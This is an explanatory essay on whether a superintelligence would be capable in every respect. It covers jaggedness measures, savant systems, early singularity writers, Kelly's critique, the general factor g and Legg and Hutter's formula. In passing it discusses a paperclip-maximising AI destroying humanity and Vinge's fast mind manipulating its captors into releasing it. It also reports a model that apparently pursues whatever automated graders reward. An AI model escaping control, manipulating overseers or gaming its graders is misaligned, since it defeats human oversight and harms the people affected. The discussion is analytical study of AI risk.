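# Would a superintelligence be intelligent in every respect, and could small, fast or incompetent AI cause the catastrophe instead?

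## What would it mean for a superintelligence to be uniformly intelligent?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually a machine, that greatly outperforms humans at practically everything. The AI of late 2026 does so at some things and fails at others that look easy. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the AI company OpenAI presented a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes four-dimensional spaces can take, in six papers dated 4 December 2026. It adds that, according to a separate build report, the proof-checking program Lean accepted the central theorem. Nine days before the date of those papers, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) described a trial in which language models controlled a simulated robot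 in ten household and factory tasks, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The robot trial also showed a milder contrast within one system. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model and the top scorer, was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and a conveyor-belt assembly task, but it too put nothing in the drum. The gaps have become subtler in on-screen work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found that the shortfalls of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 no longer consisted of simple errors. When he asked it to rebuild W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course as a website, the model got the scholarship right but made the result joyless, and did not notice until he complained.

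Results like these fit poorly with a common picture of AI's future, in which machines climb a single scale of intelligence, pass humans and keep rising. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model. They point out that even the phrase "exponential growth in intelligence" depends on it, because a growth curve needs one quantity on its vertical axis. The linear model naturally suggests the uniformity assumption, that a system far above humans in some abilities will be far above them in all.

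### Narrow, general and superintelligent

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book describes an intellect far ahead of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". A machine with a serious gap in an important domain doesn't meet that definition, so no experiment could show that superintelligences have serious gaps. But experiments can provide evidence about whether the machines people build, once they are far ahead of humans in some abilities, will be far ahead in the rest.

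Narrow AI does one thing or a few things, sometimes much better than any person. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. "Narrow" refers to the range of tasks a system can do, so even a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic, is narrow.

General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), covers many kinds of task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Researchers still disagree about how wide a range of tasks a system must cover to count as AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind recognised only two levels of breadth, narrow and general, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replied in 2025 with five, the highest of which requires the whole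 range of human cognitive tasks.

The standard of comparison also varies. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it. Mollick asks for a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that can be done on a computer, which excludes physical work.

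These choices determine what counts as a weakness. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, and one of them, the ability to produce outputs, includes motor movements, so the robot's trouble with the laundry could count as a cognitive weakness. Under Mollick's definition, that trouble doesn't affect whether a model is an AGI. Bostrom's "domains of interest" leaves open whether it counts, because someone has to decide whose interest matters.

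The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant system" for machines that fit none of these labels well. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain the term, a savant system surpasses ordinary human ability in at least one respect and falls below it in others. Schneider's examples are chatbots, which are far too broad to call narrow and have skills no human has, but also have deficits most adults don't. She warns that people who expect a humanlike AI to signal that superintelligence is near may be waiting for a stage that never comes.

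### Capability profiles and jaggedness

A capability profile lists how well a system does at each of many kinds of task. Burnell and colleagues propose to build one by giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then recording what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty. That percentage cannot exceed 100, so it would not distinguish a machine slightly better than the best person in the sample from one vastly better. It works well for telling whether a system falls below the human range in any faculty.

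Jaggedness is the degree to which a system's strengths and weaknesses are spread differently from those of humans. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn the idea into a number. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores scatter around that average. The result, z, is the distance by which the model leads or trails the average person. They then cap z at some limit in both directions, for example 3, so that one freakish score cannot swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values:

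J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the capped value for task i, and z̄ is the average of those values. Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two Google models and two tests, which are far too few to characterise either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above the average of human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, so its J is 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above both averages, by 2.29 and 0.47, and J fell to 0.91.

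The table below applies the same arithmetic to three invented systems. Each score is in human standard deviations, so the average person scores 0, and the index uses a cap of 3.

| System | Programming | Biology | Persuasion | Handling objects | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Systems A and B have the same average but very different abilities. If people's scores follow the usual bell curve, A is better than about 84 per cent of people at everything. B is better than nearly everyone at programming and biology, but worse than about 84 per cent of people at persuasion and handling objects. Someone who knew only the average would expect the two to be equally useful and dangerous. But if breaking into a certain bank's computers takes a programming skill of 2, only B can do it.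 A capability threshold is the level of an ability that a system needs before it can cause a given harm, and we can't tell from a system's average which thresholds it has crossed.

Only System C fits Bostrom's definition, and it shows that "uniform" is ambiguous. C leads humans by a wide margin everywhere, but its margin in biology is more than twice its margin in programming. With the cap, all of C's scores become 3 and the index is 0. Without the cap, the index would be about 1.9, nearly as high as B's. C is therefore uniform in the sense that it has no gaps, even though its lead varies. The uniformity assumption requires only that there be no gaps, and an uneven lead would reassure few people.

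The human baseline is also somewhat suspect. People's abilities are uneven too, and Morris and colleagues count a model as smooth if it is strong and weak where humans are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, pointing out that humans cannot detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, so the human profile would look full of gaps to a dolphin. A jaggedness score therefore measures how much a model differs from humans. That is still worth knowing, because people who hand over tasks expect a machine that manages the hard part to manage the easy part.

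### Three questions that often run together

Arguments about uniform superintelligence tend to mix three questions that can be answered separately. Is intelligence a single quantity? Would an AI that was far ahead of humans in most respects still have weaknesses? And could an AI cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent?

Even if intelligence is a single quantity, a system with a lot of it could still be weak in some respects. *A Definition of AGI* compares overall intelligence to the horsepower of an engine, and describes several critical parts of the present engine, current AI, as highly defective. An engine can have plenty of horsepower and still have a bad part. Something similar is true of people. Psychologists speak of a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across many different tests, and a person who ranks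 high on it may still be hopeless at languages.

A machine could also have no weak spots even if intelligence is not a single quantity. If engineers assembled a machine from a thousand unrelated skills and pushed each one past human level separately, no single quantity would explain its performance, but it would have no weak spots and would be a superintelligence on Bostrom's definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence is one quantity, and they also expect weak spots to last as long as machines and brains have different architectures. These claims need separate arguments, because the lack of a fair way to add up a system's abilities doesn't mean that any of them will stay low.

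The one exception would be if a single number fixed the level of every ability, so that raising it raised them all past human level together. The first answer would then determine the second. But the claim that one number fixes every ability is much stronger than the claim that a general factor exists, which still allows individual abilities to vary a lot.

The question about catastrophe depends even less on the other two. Someone may be convinced that a true superintelligence would be flawless, yet worry more about a crude self-copying program that arrives twenty years earlier. Someone else may expect every AI to keep its weak spots and find that reassuring, because they think disempowering humanity would take skill at everything. A third person may also expect weak spots but not be reassured, because they think a system like B would already be capable enough to disempower humanity. These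 people disagree about what a catastrophe requires, and a better theory of intelligence would not by itself resolve their disagreement.

### Small, fast and stupid

Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent concern systems that are very small, very fast or incompetent. "Small, fast, stupid" is only a convenient label for these arguments. They come from different writers and are about different machines, so a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

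"Small" can refer to a system's code, computing needs or physical size. A computer worm is a short program that copies itself from machine to machine. A small AI model can run on a laptop or phone, which makes it easy to copy and hard to recall. A physically small system might be a microscopic device, so far hypothetical, that builds copies of itself. In each case the harm usually comes from copying or large numbers, and the intelligence of a single copy may hardly matter.

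"Fast" means faster than people can notice and respond, so it depends on the overseers as well as the machine. A process that takes an hour is fast if somebody checks on it once a day. Speed is also partly separate from ability. A trading program with no understanding of companies can react in a tiny fraction of a second. Burnell and colleagues leave response speed off their list of ten faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. The strongest language models are poor at quick reactions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 479*, reports on Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks where acting too late can spoil the result, such as buying a ticket before the sale closes. General-purpose models do badly on it, so a model that can prove theorems may still be too slow to buy the ticket.

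Calling an AI "stupid" can mean two very different things. It can mean that people let a weak program decide something important when it lacks an ability that the decision requires. The fault then lies largely with whoever gave it the job. It can also mean that a strong system blunders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra, a current example, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Such a blunder is harder to guard against because the system's record gives people good reason to trust it.

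A ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that a system is weak overall, either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare image classifiers that mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle to the optical illusions that fool every human being, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence. But whether a system is intelligent overall may not matter for safety. A self-driving car that cannot see a particular kind of lorry is dangerous around those lorries, even if it performs well otherwise.

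### A stupid goal is different from a stupid system

Bostrom's best-known thought experiment is about a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes extremely capable and turns the Earth, including the people on it, into paperclips and paperclip factories. Most people's first reaction is that this is idiotic, and that a truly intelligent machine would realize that.

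The reaction confuses having a worthless goal with being bad at achieving goals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. By that measure the paperclip machine is highly intelligent, because it foresees resistance, acquires resources and gets what it aims at. Humans find its goal worthless, but that is no evidence of low intelligence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. A critic may reply that real intelligence includes the wisdom to pick worthwhile goals. The critic is free to use the word that way, but then needs another word for the effectiveness that would let the machine kill people.

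An incompetent system fails to achieve its own goal. For example, a program meant to keep a power grid running might misread a sensor and shut the grid down. Better perception and reasoning would help that program, but they would make the paperclip machine more dangerous.

When a model does something its user plainly did not want, it can be hard to tell from the outside whether it misunderstood the request or understood it and pursued something else. Astra's behaviour could fit either explanation, and Mowshowitz suggests both. He says the model has "very low wisdom", but also that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an automated grader will score highly, which looks more like skill applied to the wrong goal. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic have tried to measure whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing wrong goals or by being "a hot mess", taking actions that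 serve no goal at all.

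## Did early writers on the singularity assume that intelligence is one scale?

The technological singularity is a predicted time when machines more intelligent than people take over technological progress and drive it faster than people can follow. Critics accuse the writers who made the idea famous of treating intelligence as one scale. Calling machines "above" or "below" humans doesn't show that a writer believed this, because people talk about schools and restaurants the same way without believing that one number describes them. The uniformity assumption is a stronger claim, because it is a prediction about the machines people will build.

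### Good's machine designer

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) described a series of levels of machine intelligence and estimated their relative costs. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton or better would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would then develop explosively.

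Good came closer than most early writers to treating intelligence as a single scale, but he also gave evidence against one. He mentioned that computers could already play draughts and that a small lizard cannot. If intelligence were one scale and draughts measured it, the computers of 1962 would already have been more intelligent than the lizard. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines limited by it would combine a little intelligence with an immense memory, and would translate languages and write poetry at great speed, though mostly without inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

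His famous definition came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the passage with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion, which goes like this:

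1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

Although the definition requires every ability, the third step uses only the ability to design machines. A machine that designed machines better than any engineer would start the process just as well even if it could not write a decent poem.

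Designing machines may take many skills rather than one ability. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to need great skill with ordinary language, partly so that people could teach it quickly and partly because scientific imagination might depend on something like language. In the last step of his argument, he also assumes that machines better than people at designing machines would use that skill to build machines that were good at other things. Otherwise, they would leave people behind only in machine design.

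Good knew that the computers of his time were much better at some things than others. In chess, he wrote, the machine had the advantage in speed and accuracy and the human in imagination, so the two would do best together. To remedy this imbalance, he proposed combining an artificial neural network for flexible thought with an ordinary computer for formal calculation. But he also thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, it was fairly likely that they could make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. He made the uniformity assumption here, without explaining why the extra money would raise every ability together. He made it in passing, while answering a colleague who saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person when there were cheaper ways to make people.

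### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, complained that much speculation about superintelligence imagined only a faster human mind. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called such a mind weakly superhuman. He still thought it could be dangerous, and asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time. He thought that within a few of those years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that led to release.

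A strongly superhuman mind would be more than a fast one. Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would ever add up to one human insight. If not, speed and quality of thought are separate quantities, and more speed can't make up for a lack of quality. Vinge adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

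Vinge was already using two scales, and he doubted that he could describe the second. He guessed that a strongly superhuman intelligence would be a "society of mind", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's phrase for a mind made of many simpler parts, and that only some of the parts would be very competent. In describing the dream of obedient robots from Isaac Asimov's fiction, he imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities "in every way", but he thought competition would favour less restricted machines.

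In a 1997 passage that *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that the potential of computers extends "uniformly" over a boundless range of tasks, while human potential is strong only where survival long depended on it. He pictured human competence as a landscape in which arithmetic and rote memory are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. He compared computer ability to a flood rising over this landscape.

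In this picture the water is level and the land is uneven. Partway through the flood, a machine is far better than humans at arithmetic and far worse at folding clothes, even though the machine itself isn't lopsided. Moravec therefore predicted a long period of uneven results, followed by a time when even the peaks are under water. He expected the water to be level because a computer can in principle run any program. This supports uniform potential much better than uniform ability, because it shows that no task is permanently beyond computers, but not that somebody will find the program for each task or that all the programs will arrive at about the same time.

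### Lopsided minds on the way up

Of the early writers on the singularity, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believed in it, most clearly rejected the idea that intelligence is one scale. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. He described intelligence instead as a large system of specialised parts that depend on one another. The parts do internal jobs, much as the heart supplies oxygen, and a person without a heart dies rather than becoming slightly less efficient.

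Yudkowsky also expected AI abilities to be spread differently from human ones. He argued that humans and machines differ so much in design and hardware that there were no grounds for expecting "an anthropomorphic balance of domain competencies". An AI well below humans overall might still excel in a few fields, and his main example was programming. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have no sense that perceives code directly and must reason it out piece by piece. An AI with such a sense might beat people at programming before it matched them overall.

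He then asked what a machine with that one strength could do to itself, which Good had not explained. In Yudkowsky's account, an AI skilled at programming can improve the parts of itself that produce all its skills, so a strength in one field can spread to others. But he did not think just any programming skill would be enough. Optimising compilers, which turn programmers' code into faster machine instructions, surpassed people at this piece of machine design decades ago and took over most of the work without setting off an intelligence explosion. A compiler applies a fixed set of routines and stops when they find nothing more to improve. Good's argument therefore needs an ability broad enough to produce new designs.

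Even so, Yudkowsky wrote of an "intelligence ladder" and of a human "range of general intelligence", which AI would probably pass through quickly. He thought it would be too great a coincidence for every route to improvement to close at exactly the human level. His paper describes lopsided machines below and around human level and a ladder above it, but he doesn't say whether machines higher on the ladder would still be lopsided.

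Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the singularity's best-known promoter, expected narrow AI to take on more and more tasks until none were left out. In a Forbes essay quoted in Treder (2005), *Advanced Human Intelligence*, he wrote that narrow AI already permeated the economy. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, described its applications as "gradually broadening". He wrote that programs already read electrocardiograms, landed aircraft and made credit decisions, and that they increasingly combined several types of AI. He predicted that within several decades such technology would cover all human knowledge and proficiency, including emotional and moral intelligence.

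A list of skills could keep growing without ever covering everything, so Kurzweil turned to the brain to complete it. Researchers had modelled a couple of dozen of its several hundred regions, and he expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades. A machine with a working copy of every region would have no ability below the human level. It could then add computers' existing advantages, such as exact recall, speed and the direct sharing of skills between machines.

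This is an argument against gaps, because the machine would have at least human-level ability in every area, plus the advantages of a machine. But it depends on building the machine by copying the brain region by region. Developers instead trained the language models of 2026 on huge quantities of text and other data, so the models had no such minimum to inherit. Elsewhere Kurzweil writes as if intelligence were a number. He imagines a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster. He doesn't supply a unit of intelligence, so "a thousand times more intelligent" has no obvious meaning, though "a thousand times faster" does.

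In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall named the stages of AI with Greek prefixes. Hypohuman AI is below the human range, and the only danger he saw in it was that people would put it in charge of things that neither they nor it understood. Diahuman AI is crossing that range, and Hall pointed out that its abilities cross at different times. Chess playing was already above the human range, while reading and writing had not yet reached it. He therefore called the idea of human equivalence misleading. He used separate words for AI built to work alongside people and for AI with unfamiliar senses or motives, neither of which implied a level of ability.

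Hall's higher stages of AI leave out this unevenness in abilities. His model of an epihuman AI, just above the human range, is the ten smartest people you know, without their egos, copied a hundred times and all working on one project. A hyperhuman AI is a thousand epihuman AIs tightly joined together, and it can outperform the whole scientific community at any given task. Both descriptions start with very bright people and multiply them, so they cannot represent a machine that is brilliant at chess and unable to read. Hall dropped the gaps because he held that human intelligence is universal, meaning that it can learn whatever it lacks, and he expected advanced AIs to work out missing skills as they needed them. He doesn't ask how long that would take, or whether an AI would notice what it was missing.

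### Bostrom's ladder and his list

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the picture that critics most often have in mind. Borrowing from Yudkowsky, Bostrom places minds along a line and argues that the village idiot and Einstein, who seem to us to be at opposite ends, are at almost the same point. A machine may take a very long time to reach the village idiot's level, and then hardly any time to pass Einstein. Bostrom makes this point about timing by giving every mind a single position on the line.

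In the same book, Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is vastly better in quality. A single scale of intelligence can't represent these differences. Bostrom expected the differences to matter less in the long run, because any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

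When he turned to what an AI could do to the world, he stopped using a single scale. He wrote that we would learn almost nothing about a machine's abilities from knowing that its IQ was 6,455, since it might have a set of tricks for solving test questions and little else. He listed six strategic abilities: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system could have some of them and lack others. He thought an AI that was very good at the first could use it to acquire the rest, which is how Yudkowsky thought one strength could lead to many. An AI that was very good at planning might also acquire the rest, by planning how to become more intelligent.

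Yudkowsky later went further and drew up terms that compare an AI with humans in one domain at a time. The main ones are these, with his examples from board games:

| Term | Meaning within a domain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker than the humans, but sometimes surprises them | Chess programs of 1986 against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | A home computer of 1991 against a strong amateur at chess |
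| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs of 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess programs of about 2016 |
| Optimal | Nothing could play better | Draughts programs of 2007 |

The scheme labels a system separately in each domain, so it gives no overall rank. Even within one domain, a system can be superhuman without being efficient. An AI might play a game so well that it shocks the masters, yet occasionally make moves that they can see are wrong. Yudkowsky advised against the term "human-equivalent" because it suggests a machine about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, which he thought unlikely ever to exist.

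### Kelly's objection

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued that intelligence has no single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. He wrote that most technical people draw intelligence as Bostrom does, like loudness on a decibel scale, with small animals at the quiet end and geniuses at the loud end. Kelly thought this repeated the mistake of the ladder of evolution, which places fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. Bacteria have been evolving for as long as humans have, and neither is more evolved than the other.

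Kelly's evidence came largely from animals. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. Machines also exceeded people in some respects already. Kelly expected future machines to exceed us in many more, but he thought no single machine would do everything better than we do. After two centuries of industry, he argued, machines could beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine could beat an average person at all of them.

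The usual reply is that Bostrom's definition only requires being better at everything that matters, which doesn't take a single scale. A decathlete who beats a rival in all ten events is the better athlete under any points table. If each wins five events, the result depends on the table, and one can fairly say that neither is better. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered a partial order. Kelly's squirrel and dolphin are an unordered pair, but they don't show that every pair is unordered, so "smarter than humans" can still have a clear meaning.

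But the reply makes the uniformity assumption harder to believe. Suppose that 100 domains matter, and that an advanced machine has a 95 per cent chance of being far ahead in each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it is far ahead in all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the abilities are perfectly correlated, the probability is 95 per cent. Real abilities presumably fall between these extremes, so anyone who expects a superintelligence with no gaps must assume either that its abilities are fairly close to perfectly correlated or that it will find and repair its own weak spots.

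Kelly had another argument, which doesn't depend on whether minds can be ranked. Engineers cannot optimise everything at once, he wrote, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. That seems right, but a superintelligence would only have to beat people, not specialised machines. A phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera but outdoes the pocket calculator, road atlas and answering machine of 1985. A general machine can also use specialists when it needs them, as Good's neural network was to use its ordinary computer. Trade-offs make it harder to beat people at everything, but they don't make it impossible for a machine with far more resources than a brain.

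Kelly had a stronger argument when he distinguished computing in principle from computing in practice. The theory that all sufficiently powerful computers can do the same computations assumes unlimited memory and time, and real machines have neither. This weakens Moravec's case for a level flood, since a task that every computer can eventually perform may still be one that no affordable computer performs well. Kelly also asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each further level takes an exponential increase in computation and algorithmic complexity. He thus conceded something about the speed of progress but still described it as a series of levels.

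### How much of the charge is fair?

Kelly describes the ladder accurately, but he is wrong that the fear of superhuman AI depends on it. Good, Kurzweil and Bostrom sometimes wrote as if intelligence were a single quantity, mostly when discussing how soon or how fast something would happen. But Vinge separated speed from quality, Yudkowsky rejected a single essence of intelligence fifteen years before Kelly did, and Bostrom listed separate abilities in the same book as the line. These writers knew that machines' abilities were uneven. The linear model, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it, describes the early writers' shorthand better than their considered views.

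These writers assumed more firmly that the unevenness would eventually disappear. Some of them argued for this. Moravec relied on the universality of computers, Kurzweil on copying the brain, Hall on the ability to learn anything, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom on machines that improve themselves. Each of these is a reason to think that a gap could close, but not evidence of when it would close or that it must close before a machine becomes powerful enough to matter. Good and Hall spend only a sentence or two on the period before the gaps close, probably for convenience, because a mind with no weak spots is much easier to reason about than one with unknown weak spots.

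## Is intelligence a single quantity?

If a single quantity determined how well a machine did at everything, it would be easy to defend the early writers' belief that the gaps would eventually close. The best evidence for such a quantity comes from tests on people.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. Someone who does well at vocabulary will probably also do well at arithmetic and shape puzzles. Spearman explained this with one underlying variable, general intelligence, or g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarizes later research, which has found the same pattern across many populations and cultures and has found that g predicts people's education, job performance and health.

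To extract a general factor, a researcher gives many people the same set of tests and rescales the scores so that every test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researcher then works out the correlation between each pair of tests and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Statisticians call that sum the first principal component. In human testing it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance.

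Suppose there are ten tests and every pair has a correlation of 0.4. The first component then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46 per cent, of the variance, compared with 10 per cent if the tests were unrelated. That still leaves plenty of room for weak spots. Someone two standard deviations above average on the component is ahead of about 98 per cent of people. If scores follow the bell curve, that person will be about 1.4 standard deviations above average on a typical test, give or take 0.7, and will have a roughly 30 per cent chance of being below average on at least one of the ten.

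The component is a summary of test scores, and psychologists disagree about what causes it. Spearman proposed a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that no general ability was needed, because each test draws on many small mental processes and two tests that share some of them will be correlated. A more recent theory is that abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more words.

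None of these explanations means that the abilities must go together in a machine. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes and stereos than cheap ones, so a statistician could extract a general factor of car quality. But that correlation exists because of what manufacturers build and buyers want, and an engineer could still put a superb stereo in a car with no brakes. Arithmetic and vocabulary go together in people, who have the same kind of brain and mostly went to school, but a pocket calculator can only do arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that those scores correlate at best with one set of wider abilities in humans.

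A general factor also leaves out abilities that everyone has. The ADeLe Team, who study how to evaluate AI, point out that an ability nearly everyone shares explains none of the differences between people. Almost everyone can pick out a cup on a cluttered table, so this ability contributes little to g, even though the task is difficult. A machine could match the cleverest people on everything that g summarises and still be unable to find the cup.

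### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without relying on people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that description into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ.

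The remaining term, the weight, depends on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, which is a measure of its complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

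The formula gives Deep Blue a sensible score. The chess computer collects almost all the reward available in one fairly complex environment and very little elsewhere, so it scores below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. One drawback is that K can only be approximated.

The result is a single number, but it depends on the weights. The table shows the same problem with two invented systems and three abilities.

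| System | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Average with equal weights | Average if the first counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 63 |

B is more intelligent if the abilities count equally, the two tie if the first ability counts one and a half times as much as each of the others, and A is more intelligent if it counts three times as much. We can't tell from the scores which weights are right.

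Legg and Hutter's weights look less arbitrary because they come from a general principle, but they still depend on a choice of computer, since the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter thought this choice mattered little, because switching between reasonable computers changes K by at most a small fixed amount. But K is an exponent in the weights, so if a switch adds 20 bits to the description of one environment and none to another, the first environment's weight falls by a factor of about a million relative to the second's.

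Hutter later helped to show how serious this problem is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers AIXI, an idealised agent designed by Hutter that gets the highest possible score under the formula. The paper constructs computers that give enormous weight to a "dogmatic" environment, which treats the agent normally while it follows an arbitrary set of rules but gives no reward ever again once it breaks them. With a suitable choice of computer, any behaviour that a program can produce, however silly, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their computers are contrived, and most people would reject them immediately. But Leike and Hutter saw no agreed principle for deciding which computers are natural, so the formula still depends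 on an arbitrary choice, though one that fewer people will notice.

### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every attempt at a single scale will run into this problem. They imagine someone who lists all the kinds of task, weights each one, tests a system on all of them and reports that its general intelligence is 3.56. Another researcher could choose a different but equally reasonable list and weights, and get a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that intelligence has a huge number of dimensions and that any overall score is our invention.

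Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose describing intelligence as familiar or strange, instead of higher or lower, according to how much a mind resembles ours. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mental mechanisms to do so. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus moves about, finds food and mates, as we do. AI shares none of these activities with us, and its makers chose its goals. They therefore expect AI to be the strangest intelligence we have met, sometimes showing both superhuman insight and bizarre errors in the same subject.

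They build on Schneider's idea of savant systems. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) listed the deficits that made the chatbots of the time savants. They made up answers, agreed with whatever the user already thought, repeated the biases in their training data and occasionally behaved erratically. Their strengths were just as unlike ours, since nobody can write a ten-page paper in seconds. Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose abilities match those of a normal person. She doubts that developers will build one on the way to more capable systems, because they would have to make a chatbot worse at the things it does best.

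Schneider doesn't conclude that superintelligence is unlikely. She thinks a savant system could improve until it had no deficits left, without resembling a person at any stage. She also allows that AI may always lag behind humans in some respects, perhaps in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality. Her broader term "hyperintelligence" covers both savants and superintelligences.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, writing that hyperintelligence is a "much likelier outcome" than a general superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually every intellectual task. They must mean that AI will probably remain a savant, which is a substantial prediction. Read literally, their claim would be trivial, because a superintelligence is one kind of hyperintelligence.

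### Does the lack of a scale make superintelligence unlikely?

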